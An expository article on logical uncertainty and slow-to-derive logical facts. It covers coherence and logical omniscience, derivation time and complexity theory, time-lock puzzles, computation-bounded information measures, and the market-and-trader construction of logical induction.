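# Logical facts that are computable but too slow to derive, and how they limit updating in logical induction

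## Uncertainty about what one could compute

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that reasoning or computation alone would settle. Someone who knows how to compute the digits of π, but has never computed the five-thousandth, is logically uncertain about that digit. So is a chess player who judges an attack sound without having searched every reply, or a programmer who wonders which of two programs will finish sooner on a large file without running both. These people already know enough to determine the answer, but they haven't had time to work it out. A *logical fact* is a statement of this kind. The standard example is what a known program outputs.

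The subject draws on probability theory, which describes how to hold and revise degrees of belief, and the theory of computation, which describes how long it takes to work things out. It has also become a topic in agent foundations, the theory of what it would mean for a reasoner to believe and choose well, because any physical reasoner has finite time to think.

### Two ways of not knowing an output

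*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It introduces the problem with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An onlooker who knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs may still be unable to predict the output, for two possible reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss that the onlooker did not see. Or the program may ignore its input and compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, which the onlooker has never worked out.

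Ignorance of the coin is *empirical* uncertainty. Thinking about the coin for a year would not help, and somebody has to go and look. Ignorance of the digit is logical uncertainty, and a person alone in a room with enough paper could remove it. As a matter of betting the two feel much alike, since an onlooker would probably take even odds on the output in either case. They come apart only over what would end the uncertainty. (One can of course learn the digit by looking, too, from a printed table or from the computer's own output wire. What makes it a logical fact is that looking is optional.)

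Most real ignorance combines missing facts about the world with unfinished calculations. An engineer may not know how hard the wind will blow on a bridge, and may also not have worked out what a given wind would do to it. Weather records help only with the first problem.

### Why ordinary probability has no room for it

Probability theory has a well-developed rule for learning from observation, called *conditioning*. After one learns B, the new probability of A is the old probability of A-and-B divided by the old probability of B.

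new Pr(A) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(B)

If a fair die has landed out of sight, a six has probability 1/6. Learning that the number is even, which had probability 1/2, raises the probability of a six to (1/6)/(1/2), or 1/3. Bayes' theorem is the same rule rearranged, and it works very well for dice and coins.

With logical facts the rule has nothing to do, and the reason lies in what probabilities must be like before any conditioning starts. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call an assignment of probabilities *coherent* if it meets two demands. Every theorem gets probability 1. And where two statements provably cannot both hold, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. The first demand already looks harsh, and it is tempting to soften it by asking for certainty only about trivial truths, such as 1 + 1 = 2, while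 leaving the hard theorems open. The softening fails. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that it happens to be true. Then:

1. Whenever A implies B as a matter of logic, Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).
2. φ is a theorem, so every truth implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2.
3. Hence Pr(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ Pr(φ), and since the left side is 1, Pr(φ) is 1 as well.

The first line is hard to give up because B holds in every situation in which A holds, so B can hardly be less likely than A. The second line holds too, though it sounds odd because 1 + 1 = 2 has no bearing on the digits of π. In logic, "A implies B" rules out only the case where A is true and B is false, and a calculation that proves φ from no premises rules out that case for any A. The argument does not apply to the coin. No calculation proves that the coin came up heads, so 1 + 1 = 2 does not logically imply heads, and heads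 can keep its probability of one half.

If the digit is not 7, the same three lines applied to the negation of φ give φ probability 0. So the claim about the digit must have probability 0 or 1, which rules out the 1/10 that nearly anyone would give it.

Coherent probabilities require *logical omniscience*, which means being certain of every logical consequence of what one believes. Philosophers met the same difficulty in the logic of knowledge, which does not use numerical probabilities. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, trace it to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work. Hintikka represented a person's uncertainty as a set of possible worlds and counted a statement as believed if it was true in all of them. Anything that follows from such statements is also true in all of those worlds, so the person believes every consequence of their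 beliefs. Critics objected that no one is like this. Robert Stalnaker, whom the paper quotes, also objected that computation would be an unintelligible activity for someone who is deductively omniscient, since they would have nothing left to find out by it.

The arithmetic of conditioning supports Stalnaker's view. Suppose somebody has just proved a theorem B. A coherent reasoner already gave B probability 1, so A-and-B was as probable as A, and dividing by 1 leaves the probability of A unchanged. If B is instead the denial of a theorem, its probability was 0 and the division is undefined. Either way, the reasoner learns nothing from the computation. Garrabrant and colleagues report that mathematicians responded differently when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes. They were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs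 of primes differ by two. This seems reasonable, but a coherent reasoner could not respond that way, because it would already have been certain of Zhang's theorem.

### Facts in hand, facts in reach, facts out of reach

How far a real reasoner falls short of omniscience about a fact depends on the fact's *derivation time*, which is the time that this particular reasoner needs to compute or prove it. Many people know the first few digits of π by heart and can use them at once. Anyone with a laptop can compute the 87,653rd digit within a minute, so a person who doesn't know it just hasn't computed it yet. The 10^100th digit is equally definite, and a short, familiar program would print it, but no known method would finish in any amount of time that a physical reasoner could hope to have.

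A reasoner may have already derived a logical fact, be able to derive it in the time available, or need more time than it has. Which of these applies depends on the reasoner and the deadline. For example, someone with a pencil and one afternoon cannot compute the 87,653rd digit of π. Coherence requires probability 1 for all three kinds of fact.

Klassen and colleagues offer a way to represent these differences. They keep *implicit* belief for everything that follows from what the reasoner holds, whatever the effort, and add *levels*, where a statement belongs to level k if the reasoner could confirm it with at most k units of effort. A unit is one split into cases, in which the reasoner supposes p, then supposes not-p, and checks whether the same conclusion follows from both. Take someone who has heard that the dog barked or the alarm rang, and also that if either of those things happened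 then the neighbours woke. On these definitions, the conclusion that the neighbours woke is missing from level 0, which allows no splitting, even though the inference seems immediate. It is at level 1 because one split confirms it. If the dog barked, the neighbours woke, and if it didn't, the alarm rang and they still woke. The conclusion was an implicit belief from the start.

The number of nested suppositions is a crude measure of computing time, and such a small example makes the reasoner seem unintelligent. The conditional form is still useful because the levels describe what someone *would* believe after a given amount of effort and leave open how much effort to make.

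Undecidable sentences are different from facts that are merely very slow to derive. A sentence is undecidable in a given theory, say Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers), if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent theory of this kind has such sentences. A search through the theory's proofs would never settle one of them, whereas a search for the 10^100th digit would end, and one can estimate in advance roughly how long it would take.

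A coherent assignment can give an undecidable sentence any probability between 0 and 1, as long as its probabilities are consistent with one another. In effect, it distributes probability over all the consistent ways of assigning truth values to the sentences that the axioms leave open. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant et al.) describes this as the state of someone who has thought forever, proved everything provable and refuted everything refutable. Such a person may still be uncertain about undecidable sentences, but not about anything that further computation could settle.

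One cannot always tell whether a statement has a proof that is too long to find or no proof at all. A mathematician who has searched for years for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) cannot be sure which is the case. Statements about programs that are known to halt do not have this ambiguity, which is why this literature so often uses digits of π as examples.

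### Good, Savage and Hacking

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the statistician I. J. Good briefly discusses degrees of belief in mathematical theorems, using the example that the millionth digit of π is a 7. Under his axioms, the probability of this proposition is either 1 or 0. Since nobody had calculated the digit, he thought it natural, at least for betting, to say the probability was about 1/10, but he conceded that he had to reject this judgment under his theory, as under most others.

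Good also proposed a repair to his axiom that equivalent propositions have the same probability. The new version requires this only "if you have seen that" the two are equivalent. Whether a set of beliefs is unreasonable then depends on when one asks, since beliefs that were reasonable yesterday can become unreasonable today if the person has done some algebra overnight. Good noted that people often rely on unproved mathematical judgments in practice. Those who do applied mathematics routinely assume that a sequence has nearly reached its limit because the last three terms they computed are close together, and chess players rely on similar judgments.

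The repair allows a probability of 1/10 but gives no reason to prefer it. Before the calculation, the new axiom also allows a probability of 9/10 for a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this objection against every proposal that only relaxes the rules until a proof arrives, because how to set the probabilities in the meantime is still an open question. A person who felt almost sure, without grounds, that the 10^100th digit was a 9 would be reasoning badly, and a theory of logical uncertainty ought to explain why.

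Leonard Savage, who did much to establish the view of probability as personal confidence, was at first more inclined to accept the difficulty. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, a revision of a 1954 book) describes an idealised rational person who, according to a footnote, "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions". Savage therefore doubted that George Pólya's sketch of a theory of the probability of mathematical conjectures could ever become truly formal, though he added that Bruno de Finetti seemed more hopeful. The next page lists things a person might be uncertain about, including rotten eggs, yesterday's temperature in Chicago and, in some tension with the footnote, the complete decimal expansion of π. Savage admitted that this last example was "a little anomalous", since a person could in principle know any of the expansion by thinking hard enough.

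Savage's 1967 paper *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* considers a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. That person can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. In an invented example, a correct guess wins ten dollars and the machine time needed to be certain costs fifty. A blind guess is worth one dollar on average, and computing the digit first loses forty dollars overall, but the theory still requires computing it. Savage asked whether the theory could make "allowance within it for the cost of thinking" or whether the attempt would end in paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking opened his own 1967 paper with this passage.

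Good's example of the millionth digit shows that the theory leaves out a sensible degree of belief. Savage's bet shows that this missing belief may also be the best one to act on, because obtaining the true answer can be a mistake. Hacking replied that the difficulty was entirely general and concerned logical consequence itself. It affects an engineer halfway through a bridge calculation as much as a gambler betting on a digit. Hacking thought that a formal theory could accommodate uncertainty about mathematics, and Savage recorded that opinion, without endorsing it, in a note to the second edition of his book.

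The matter was still unsettled half a century later, when *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties of reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner, listed logical uncertainty as an open problem. It illustrates the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he can model completely in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of button presses would produce. Emmy acts in the real world. Because she is part of that world, and therefore smaller than it, she cannot hold even one complete and accurate model of it in her mind. Standard probability theory describes Alexei, although all real reasoners are in Emmy's position.

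What a person knows about π bears on how they should bet on a digit that nobody will ever compute. They can reasonably assign probability 1/10 to the digit having a particular value, and would be wrong to assign 9/10. This person is unlike Alexei, who already knows every fact that follows from what he knows. They also don't fit the stricter view that Emmy knows nothing about such a fact until her computation ends. This leaves the question of in what sense a fact is available to a reasoner that cannot finish computing it.

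## What makes a fact too slow to derive

The *derivation time* of a logical fact can't usefully be defined as the number of steps the fastest program takes to settle whether it is true, because under that definition every fact is quick to derive.

### The one-line program

For any yes-or-no question that has a definite answer, some program gives the right answer in a single step. For example, if one program prints "yes" and stops, and another prints "no" and stops, one of them correctly answers whether the 10^100th digit of π is even. The same is true for Goldbach's conjecture and for whether White can force a win at chess. Nobody knows which of the two programs is right in these cases, but that doesn't affect their running time. A program could also answer any of a million such questions quickly by looking up the answer in a stored table.

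Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, avoids this difficulty by measuring infinite families of questions. One such family is "Is the nth digit of π even?" for every n. No finite table holds all the answers, so a program that gives them all needs a method for working them out. Its running time is then the number of steps it takes as a function of the question's length. The number 10^100 takes only 101 digits to write, but the known methods for finding the 10^100th digit of π take at least about 10^100 steps.

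Complexity theorists call a method *efficient* if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some polynomial in the length n of its input, such as n² or n³, and inefficient if the number grows exponentially, as 2^n does. School multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, so it is efficient. Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, admits that the line is crude, because a method that took 1.00000001^n steps would in practice be faster than one that took n^10000, but he keeps it because such cases seldom come up.

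Aaronson suggests that knowing an answer often means having a fast method for a family of questions. In an example he borrows from Stalnaker, most people can work out fairly quickly that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1591. The two answers have the same content, but people learn a fast method for multiplication at school and don't learn one for factoring.

An obvious objection is that every question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" (does it have factors other than itself and 1?) is a case of deciding whether a large number is composite, which people find very hard. It is also a case of deciding whether a large number ending in 0 is composite, which is trivial. Aaronson replies that the difficulty depends on whether the person knows a fast method for *some* family that contains the question and recognises that the question belongs to it, so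 someone who overlooks the final 0 will find the question hard.

This also deals with the one-line program that prints "yes". Anyone can run it, but to have grounds for trusting its answer to a question about the 10^100th digit of π, they would have to compute the digit or find some other argument. Derivation time has to include the time spent finding out which program to trust. It is therefore defined either for a family of questions or for a single question together with the methods a particular reasoner has.

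The time needed to derive what a program prints can also differ greatly from the time the program takes to run. A program that counts to 10^100 and then prints 7 would outlast the Sun, but anyone can tell its output by reading it. Conversely, a clear definition can describe a number that nobody knows how to find quickly. When Aaronson wrote, the largest known prime was 2^43112609 − 1. Mathematicians would not count "the first prime larger than 2^43112609 − 1" as a known prime, although it exists, a known program would find it, and one can calculate a limit on how many steps the program would need. Aaronson's explanation is that there is a fast method for writing out the digits of 2^k − 1, but nobody knows a comparably fast method that provably finds the next prime after it.

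Some families have no fastest program to measure. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that, for certain computable functions, every program that computes the function has an equivalent that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs.

Because complexity theory measures difficulty across families of problems, it has little to offer on fixed, finite ones. Aaronson estimates that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes something like 10^60 steps, which is efficient by the theory's definition because any constant number of steps is. He thinks results about ever larger boards still help to explain why nobody plays perfect chess, though he grants that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience.

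### Questions that no fast method can answer

People may find a question slow only because they haven't yet thought of the right method. For some families of questions, however, mathematicians have proved that no fast method exists. The main tool is the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965. Let f(n) be a time limit that a machine can count out for itself, as it can with n² or 2^n. Then there is a family of yes-or-no questions that some program answers in roughly f(n) × log f(n) steps, and that no program can answer in a number of steps that grows more slowly than f(n). (The exact form applies to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and the extra factor of log f(n) pays for one machine to imitate another.)

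The proof builds a program that disagrees with every fast program. It uses the fact that a program is itself a piece of text, so one can give it to another program, or to itself, as input. With a limit of 2^n steps, it goes as follows:

1. Let D be a program that takes as input the text of any program M, with n symbols. D runs M on M's own text for up to 2^n steps.
2. If M answers "yes" in that time, D answers "no". If M answers "no", or fails to finish, D answers "yes".
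3. Suppose that some M always gives the same answers as D but takes only polynomial time. Since 2^n eventually overtakes any polynomial, M finishes within D's limit as long as its text is long enough. If the text is too short, one can add useless lines to it without changing what M does.
4. Given this text, D answers the opposite of what M answers. So M does not always agree with D after all.

D always stops after a little more than 2^n steps, so its questions can be answered in exponential time, but no method can answer them in polynomial time. Aaronson describes the argument as a scaled-down version of Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. If a fast machine could always do a slower machine's work, one could build a machine that predicted its own output and then printed something else, which is impossible.

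Each of D's answers is a logical fact, and any reasoner limited to polynomial time must get infinitely many of them wrong or leave them open, because useless lines can be added to its program without limit. It might still guess well on most of them, since the proof rules out only methods that are right in every case.

Chess, unlike D, is a natural example. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that when chess is generalised to an n × n board with no limit on the number of moves, deciding who can force a win is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time method for it exists.

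### Checking an answer and finding one

For many problems that seem hard, nobody has a proof of this kind. A completed Sudoku grid takes a minute to check, but filling it in may take all evening. There may be a quick way to fill in every such grid that mathematicians have missed. To state this problem exactly, complexity theorists sort families of yes-or-no questions into classes. Four of these classes matter here, and in each, n is the length of the question.

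| Class | What membership requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program answers every question in polynomial time | Is 1591 equal to 43 × 37? |
| NP | Every "yes" has supporting evidence that a program can check in polynomial time | Does this n × n Sudoku have a solution? |
| EXPTIME | A program answers every question in exponential time | Can White force a win from this position in n × n chess? |
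| NEXPTIME | Every "yes" has supporting evidence, perhaps exponentially long, that a program can check in exponential time | Does this statement have a formal proof of at most N symbols? |

In the last example, N is written in ordinary digits, so a hundred digits are enough to ask about a proof of nearly 10^100 symbols. Just reading such a proof would take that many steps.

Each class in the table contains the one above it. For instance, EXPTIME contains NP because a program with exponential time can try every possible piece of evidence. The program D shows that P and EXPTIME differ. In 1972 Stephen Cook proved a hierarchy theorem for problems whose answers one can check, which implies that NP and NEXPTIME also differ. No accepted proof settles whether any two neighbouring classes in the table differ, though most specialists expect that they all do. Since P and EXPTIME differ, NP must differ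 from at least one of them, but nobody has shown which.

In 1956, well before these classes had names, Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols (Aaronson discusses the letter). A computer can settle this by checking every string of n symbols, but for n = 1000 there are at least 2^1000 strings, and the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search ends. Gödel pointed out that a much faster method might exist. If it took only about n or n² steps, he wrote, machines could completely replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions. A mathematician could choose a very large n, and if the machine found no proof, there would be no reason to think about the problem any further.

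If n² can be replaced by any polynomial, Gödel's question is equivalent to whether P equals NP. That was still open when Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) appeared at the end of November 2026, although proofs for related problems had begun to appear. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs that VP and VNP, the counterparts of P and NP for calculations with polynomials, differ. Leslie Valiant had posed the problem in 1979. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result does not imply that P and NP differ. Both companies supplied versions that a computer can check line by line, but there was not yet any public record of a full review by independent mathematicians. According to the same article, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

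Either answer would leave much unsettled about how hard particular logical facts are to derive. A proof that P equals NP might come with a method too slow to use, according to Axios. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method solves every Sudoku of every size, but many individual grids, perhaps including all the ones people care about, could still be easy.

### Facts with very long proofs

A thousand and one pigeons cannot fit into a thousand holes with only one pigeon to a hole, as a person can see by counting. One can also write the claim as a long formula of "and", "or" and "not", and give it to one of the standard programs that test whether such formulas can be true. According to Aaronson, the program tries one arrangement of pigeons after another, for a number of steps exponential in the number of pigeons, without detecting the general reason they all fail. Researchers have proved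 that this is unavoidable for large classes of such programs, because the forms of argument they use allow no short proof of the claim, although there is a short proof that uses counting.

In 1936 Gödel showed how extreme this effect can be. Consider the following sentence, where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros:

"Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols."

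Suppose that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If it had such a short proof of the sentence, the sentence would be false, and Peano arithmetic could refute it by checking the proof. Peano arithmetic would then both prove and refute the sentence, which a consistent theory cannot do. So there is no short proof, and the sentence is true.

Peano arithmetic does prove the sentence, but only with a proof too long for the physical universe to hold. One such proof consists of checking each of the finitely many strings of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirming that it is not a proof of the sentence. The argument in the previous paragraph becomes a proof of only a few lines if we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself.

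Gödel's *speed-up theorem* is the general version. It applies to a consistent theory and a suitably stronger one. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some statement provable in both theories has a shortest proof in the weaker theory that is longer than f(n), where n is the length of its shortest proof in the stronger theory.

The googolplex sentence refers to its own proofs, which may make it seem contrived, but Harvey Friedman found examples without this self-reference. One concerns lists of tree diagrams in which the kth tree has at most k + 10 branching points and ends. In any sufficiently long list of this kind, some tree fits inside a later one. Peano arithmetic proves this, but its shortest proof has at least as many symbols as a tower of a thousand 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). There is a short proof in a theory that also has axioms about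 infinite sets of numbers.

A reasoner that accepts only Peano arithmetic would take too long to derive these facts, while one that accepts slightly more can derive them easily. Faster hardware would be of no practical help to the first reasoner. It would gain more from asking whether it has good reason to trust its own axioms.

### Steps that have to wait for one another

Many slow computations finish sooner on more machines. A thousand computers searching for the right key among a trillion can each try a billion keys, which takes a thousandth of the time one computer would need. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it before a certain amount of time had passed, an idea they credit to Timothy May. If they used a cipher with a fairly short key, an opponent with many computers could split up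 the search, and a lucky one might find the key early. They therefore needed a computation whose steps had to happen one after another, so that adding machines would not speed it up.

Their puzzle uses repeated squaring. The maker picks two large secret primes, p and q, and multiplies them to get n. The maker then publishes n, a starting number a and a number of steps t. To solve the puzzle, one squares a and keeps the remainder after division by n, squares that remainder and again keeps the remainder, and so on t times. The result is

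b = a^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The number b unlocks the message. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers have nothing to do.

The maker has a shortcut. By Euler's theorem, anyone who knows p and q can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), provided that a shares no factor with n. Suppose that p = 3, q = 11, a = 2 and t = 5, so that n = 33. The solver's five squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. The maker computes (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20, finds that 2^5 = 32 leaves a remainder of 12 after division by 20, and works out that 2^12 = 4096 leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 33. The shortcut saves no work with numbers this small. But if t is in the trillions and n has hundreds of digits, the solver has to do trillions of squarings, while the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications,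 which take well under a second. How long the same logical fact takes to derive therefore depends on whether the reasoner knows p and q.

Rivest set a puzzle of this kind in 1999 for the 35th birthday of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, and intended it to last 35 years. In the version that The Register (2019) quotes, n has 616 digits and t is 79,685,186,856,218. According to notes on his later talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he arrived at about 80 trillion by estimating that a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings a second. He assumed that computers would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that. At the 1999 speed the puzzle would have taken about 840 years, so the 35-year figure depended almost entirely on this forecast.

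The LCS35 puzzle held for 20 years. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer in Belgium, found the answer on 15 April 2019 after three years and three months of computing. His ordinary desktop processor must have averaged nearly 800,000 squarings a second. A second team finished less than a month later, after only two months of computing on a specially programmed chip. In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest commented that the challenge of doing 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken", but that the resources needed for each squaring had fallen much further than he predicted. He had correctly predicted the number of steps but not how long each would take. His replacement puzzle uses a larger n and requires 2^56 squarings, about 900 times as many, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes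 new time lock puzzle* (2019).

Even the number of steps required is conjectural. A fast way to factor n would let the solver use the maker's shortcut, and Rivest and colleagues said only that they knew of no obvious way to spread the squarings over many machines. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that slow problems exist, but proving that a particular, useful problem is slow is usually much harder.

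### How much a bounded reader can learn from a message

In the time-lock puzzle, the published numbers determine the message, so anyone who has them has, in one sense, all the information. But recovering the message still takes years of computation. The usual theory of information, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, doesn't capture this delay because it measures how much the numbers determine about the message without accounting for the computation needed to recover it.

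Suppose a general sends one of two orders, "attack" or "retreat", which an enemy thinks equally likely. The general uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of the matching secret key can easily decrypt. With unlimited time, the enemy could try every possible secret key until one matched. The encrypted text therefore determines the order, and by Shannon's measure it carries one bit of information about it. An enemy with only a week still gives each order a probability of one half.

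Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the reader. Let V be the set of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. Each method gives probabilities for an unknown Y, and one scores it by its *surprise*, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the truth. A probability of one half costs one bit of surprise, and certainty in the truth costs none. Write H_V(Y) for the lowest average surprise that any method in V achieves without seeing the message X, and H_V(Y | X) for the lowest it achieves after seeing X. The *V-information* that X carries about Y is the improvement:

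I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

For the enemy with a week, the average surprise is one bit before seeing the encrypted text and almost exactly one bit afterwards, so the V-information is about zero. If someone decrypts the text for the enemy, the surprise drops to zero and the V-information rises to one bit. The general's own officers hold the secret key, so decryption is one of the methods in their V, and the encrypted text itself gives them one bit of V-information.

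In Shannon's theory, processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about something else. V-information breaks this rule by allowing computation to create usable information, which Xu and colleagues present as an advantage. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also uses encrypted text as an example, since decrypting it increases what the reader can use. If V contains every possible function, V-information reduces to Shannon's measure. The unbounded reader is then a special case, as the logically omniscient reasoner is in the theory of belief.

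V-information is about a chosen target, such as the general's order. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much there is to learn from a body of data as a whole. The measure uses the shortest two-part description of the data. One part is a model that has to run within a fixed time limit, and the other records whatever the model fails to predict. The *epiplexity* of the data is the amount of information in the model. The rest is unpredictable to an observer with that time limit, even if an observer with more time would find a pattern in it.

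A novel in plain English has a lot of epiplexity, because a model of its spelling, grammar and characters saves more space than it takes up. If a strong cipher scrambles the same novel, no model that runs in reasonable time can predict the next symbol better than chance. The shortest description is then a trivial model plus a complete copy of the scrambled text, so the epiplexity is close to zero. According to the paper, epiplexity measures only how much structure an observer can extract, and that structure may be useless for a given task.

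Neither measure directly gives a probability for a single logical fact. V-information, for example, has a version of the one-line program problem. Let Y be whether the 10^100th digit of π is even, and suppose that V includes one method that assigns probability 1 to even and another that assigns probability 1 to odd. One of them is right and has a surprise of zero. H_V(Y) is defined by the best method in V, so it is also zero, as though the reader had nothing left to find out. The definition uses the true answer to pick the best method, but a reader who cannot compute the digit has to choose between the two methods without knowing that answer.

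## How a logical inductor takes in logical facts

A reader who cannot compute the 10^100th digit of π can still check how well different prediction methods did on earlier digits. *Logical induction* relies on track records of this kind. Every efficient prediction method may bet on logical facts, and a set of probabilities is good if no method can keep winning against it forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner as someone filling in a huge spreadsheet. Each row is a sentence in a formal language, and each column is a day. On day n, the reasoner fills in column n with a probability for each sentence. Recording these probabilities separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. A "day" is one round of this work. It has no fixed length, and the reasoner may compute more in each round than in the one before.

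### The deductive process

The reasoner receives proven statements from a *deductive process*, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, in which each set contains the one before. One can think of it as a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. In the standard example, D_n, the set for day n, contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A theorem whose shortest proof has a million characters arrives on day one million. Gödel's sentence about proofs with fewer than a googolplex symbols would not arrive before day googolplex.

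The definition doesn't require the process to be quick or to release theorems in a sensible order. For most results, though, the process must be *complete* for some theory, which means that the theorems it releases eventually rule out everything inconsistent with that theory and nothing else.

### Prices and traders

A *market* assigns every sentence φ a price P_n(φ) on each day n. The price must be a computable rational number between 0 and 1. A share of φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 0.75. Traders can buy or sell any number of shares at the listed price, as if a dealer had to accept every order.

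Nothing so far stops a market from pricing 1 + 1 = 2 at five cents, or pricing both a sentence and its negation at 90 cents. A limit on how much traders can win rules out such prices.

A *trader* is a program that takes the day number n and outputs an order for that day in time polynomial in n. The order is a formula that gives the number of shares to buy at each possible price. For example, a trader might order 0.8 − p shares of φ, where p is today's price. It then buys half a share if the price is 30 cents and sells a tenth of a share if the price is 90 cents. The formula can use the prices of any sentences on any day up to and including today, and combine them by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and division by numbers that are at least 1.

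The time limit applies only to writing the formula. Working out the day's prices may take far longer, but the trader doesn't have to do that. The trader also doesn't receive the list D_n, so it has to use its own computing time to check whether the process has released a certain theorem.

All the permitted operations are continuous, so a small change in prices can't make an order jump. Garrabrant and colleagues need this restriction because their construction sets prices in response to the orders, while the orders depend on the prices. For example, Gödel's methods let one write the sentence "Today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" in arithmetic. Without the restriction, a trader could buy one share of it at any price below 50 cents and sell one share at any other price. That trader would profit at every possible price. At 49 cents, for instance, the sentence is true, so the trader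 pays 49 cents for a share worth a dollar, and at 50 cents it is false, so the trader receives 50 cents for a worthless share.

With continuous orders, the trader can only approximate this. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and change its order along a straight line in between, ordering nothing at exactly 50 cents. In effect, traders can read prices only to a finite precision.

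### What unsettled shares are worth

To judge whether a trader is winning, we have to value its shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted, so the definition considers every way those sentences could still turn out. A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence. It is *plausible* on day n if it makes every sentence in D_n true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". For example, "A and B" must be true exactly when A and B are both true. A trader's *plausible net worth* is the value of its cash and shares in one of these worlds. Shares can be worth different amounts in different worlds, so a trader usually has a range of plausible net worths.

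Many plausible worlds are logically impossible. "The 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" and "the 87,653rd digit of π is an 8" count as separate units, since neither is built from the other with "and", "or" or "not". A world in which both are true is therefore plausible until the deductive process releases sentences that rule it out. Garrabrant and colleagues use this weak notion of consistency because a program can check whether finitely many truth values respect "and", "or" and "not", whereas no program can decide in general which sentences are consistent with Peano arithmetic.

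A trader *exploits* a market if its net worth, taken over all days and every world plausible on each day, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

The paper's own example is a market that prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents every day, and a trader that buys one share every day. Suppose that the deductive process releases the proof on day 10. The trader's position then develops as follows:

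| Day | Shares held | Total paid | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | +$4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| 11 | 11 | $5.50 | +$5.50 | +$5.50 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | +$50.00 |

Up to day 9 there are plausible worlds in which 1 + 1 = 2 is false and the shares are worthless. On day 10 those worlds are no longer plausible. From then on the trader gains 50 cents a day without risk, and it never had more than $4.50 to lose. If the proof had taken a million days, the trader would have risked about half a million dollars, but it would still exploit the market, because the definition requires only that the risk has some limit, however large.

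A trader that keeps making a profit does not exploit the market if its possible losses have no limit. Suppose that the price of some sentence keeps swinging up and down, and a trader buys 10 shares cheaply and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. It gains on every batch, but the amount it could lose grows without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the process will never settle. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but cannot prove or refute either sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for five dollars in total. Once the process releases "φ or ψ", at least ten of these shares are worth a dollar each in every plausible world, which guarantees a gain of at least five dollars. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

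### The criterion

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* for a given deductive process if no efficient trader exploits it. Such a market is a *logical inductor*.

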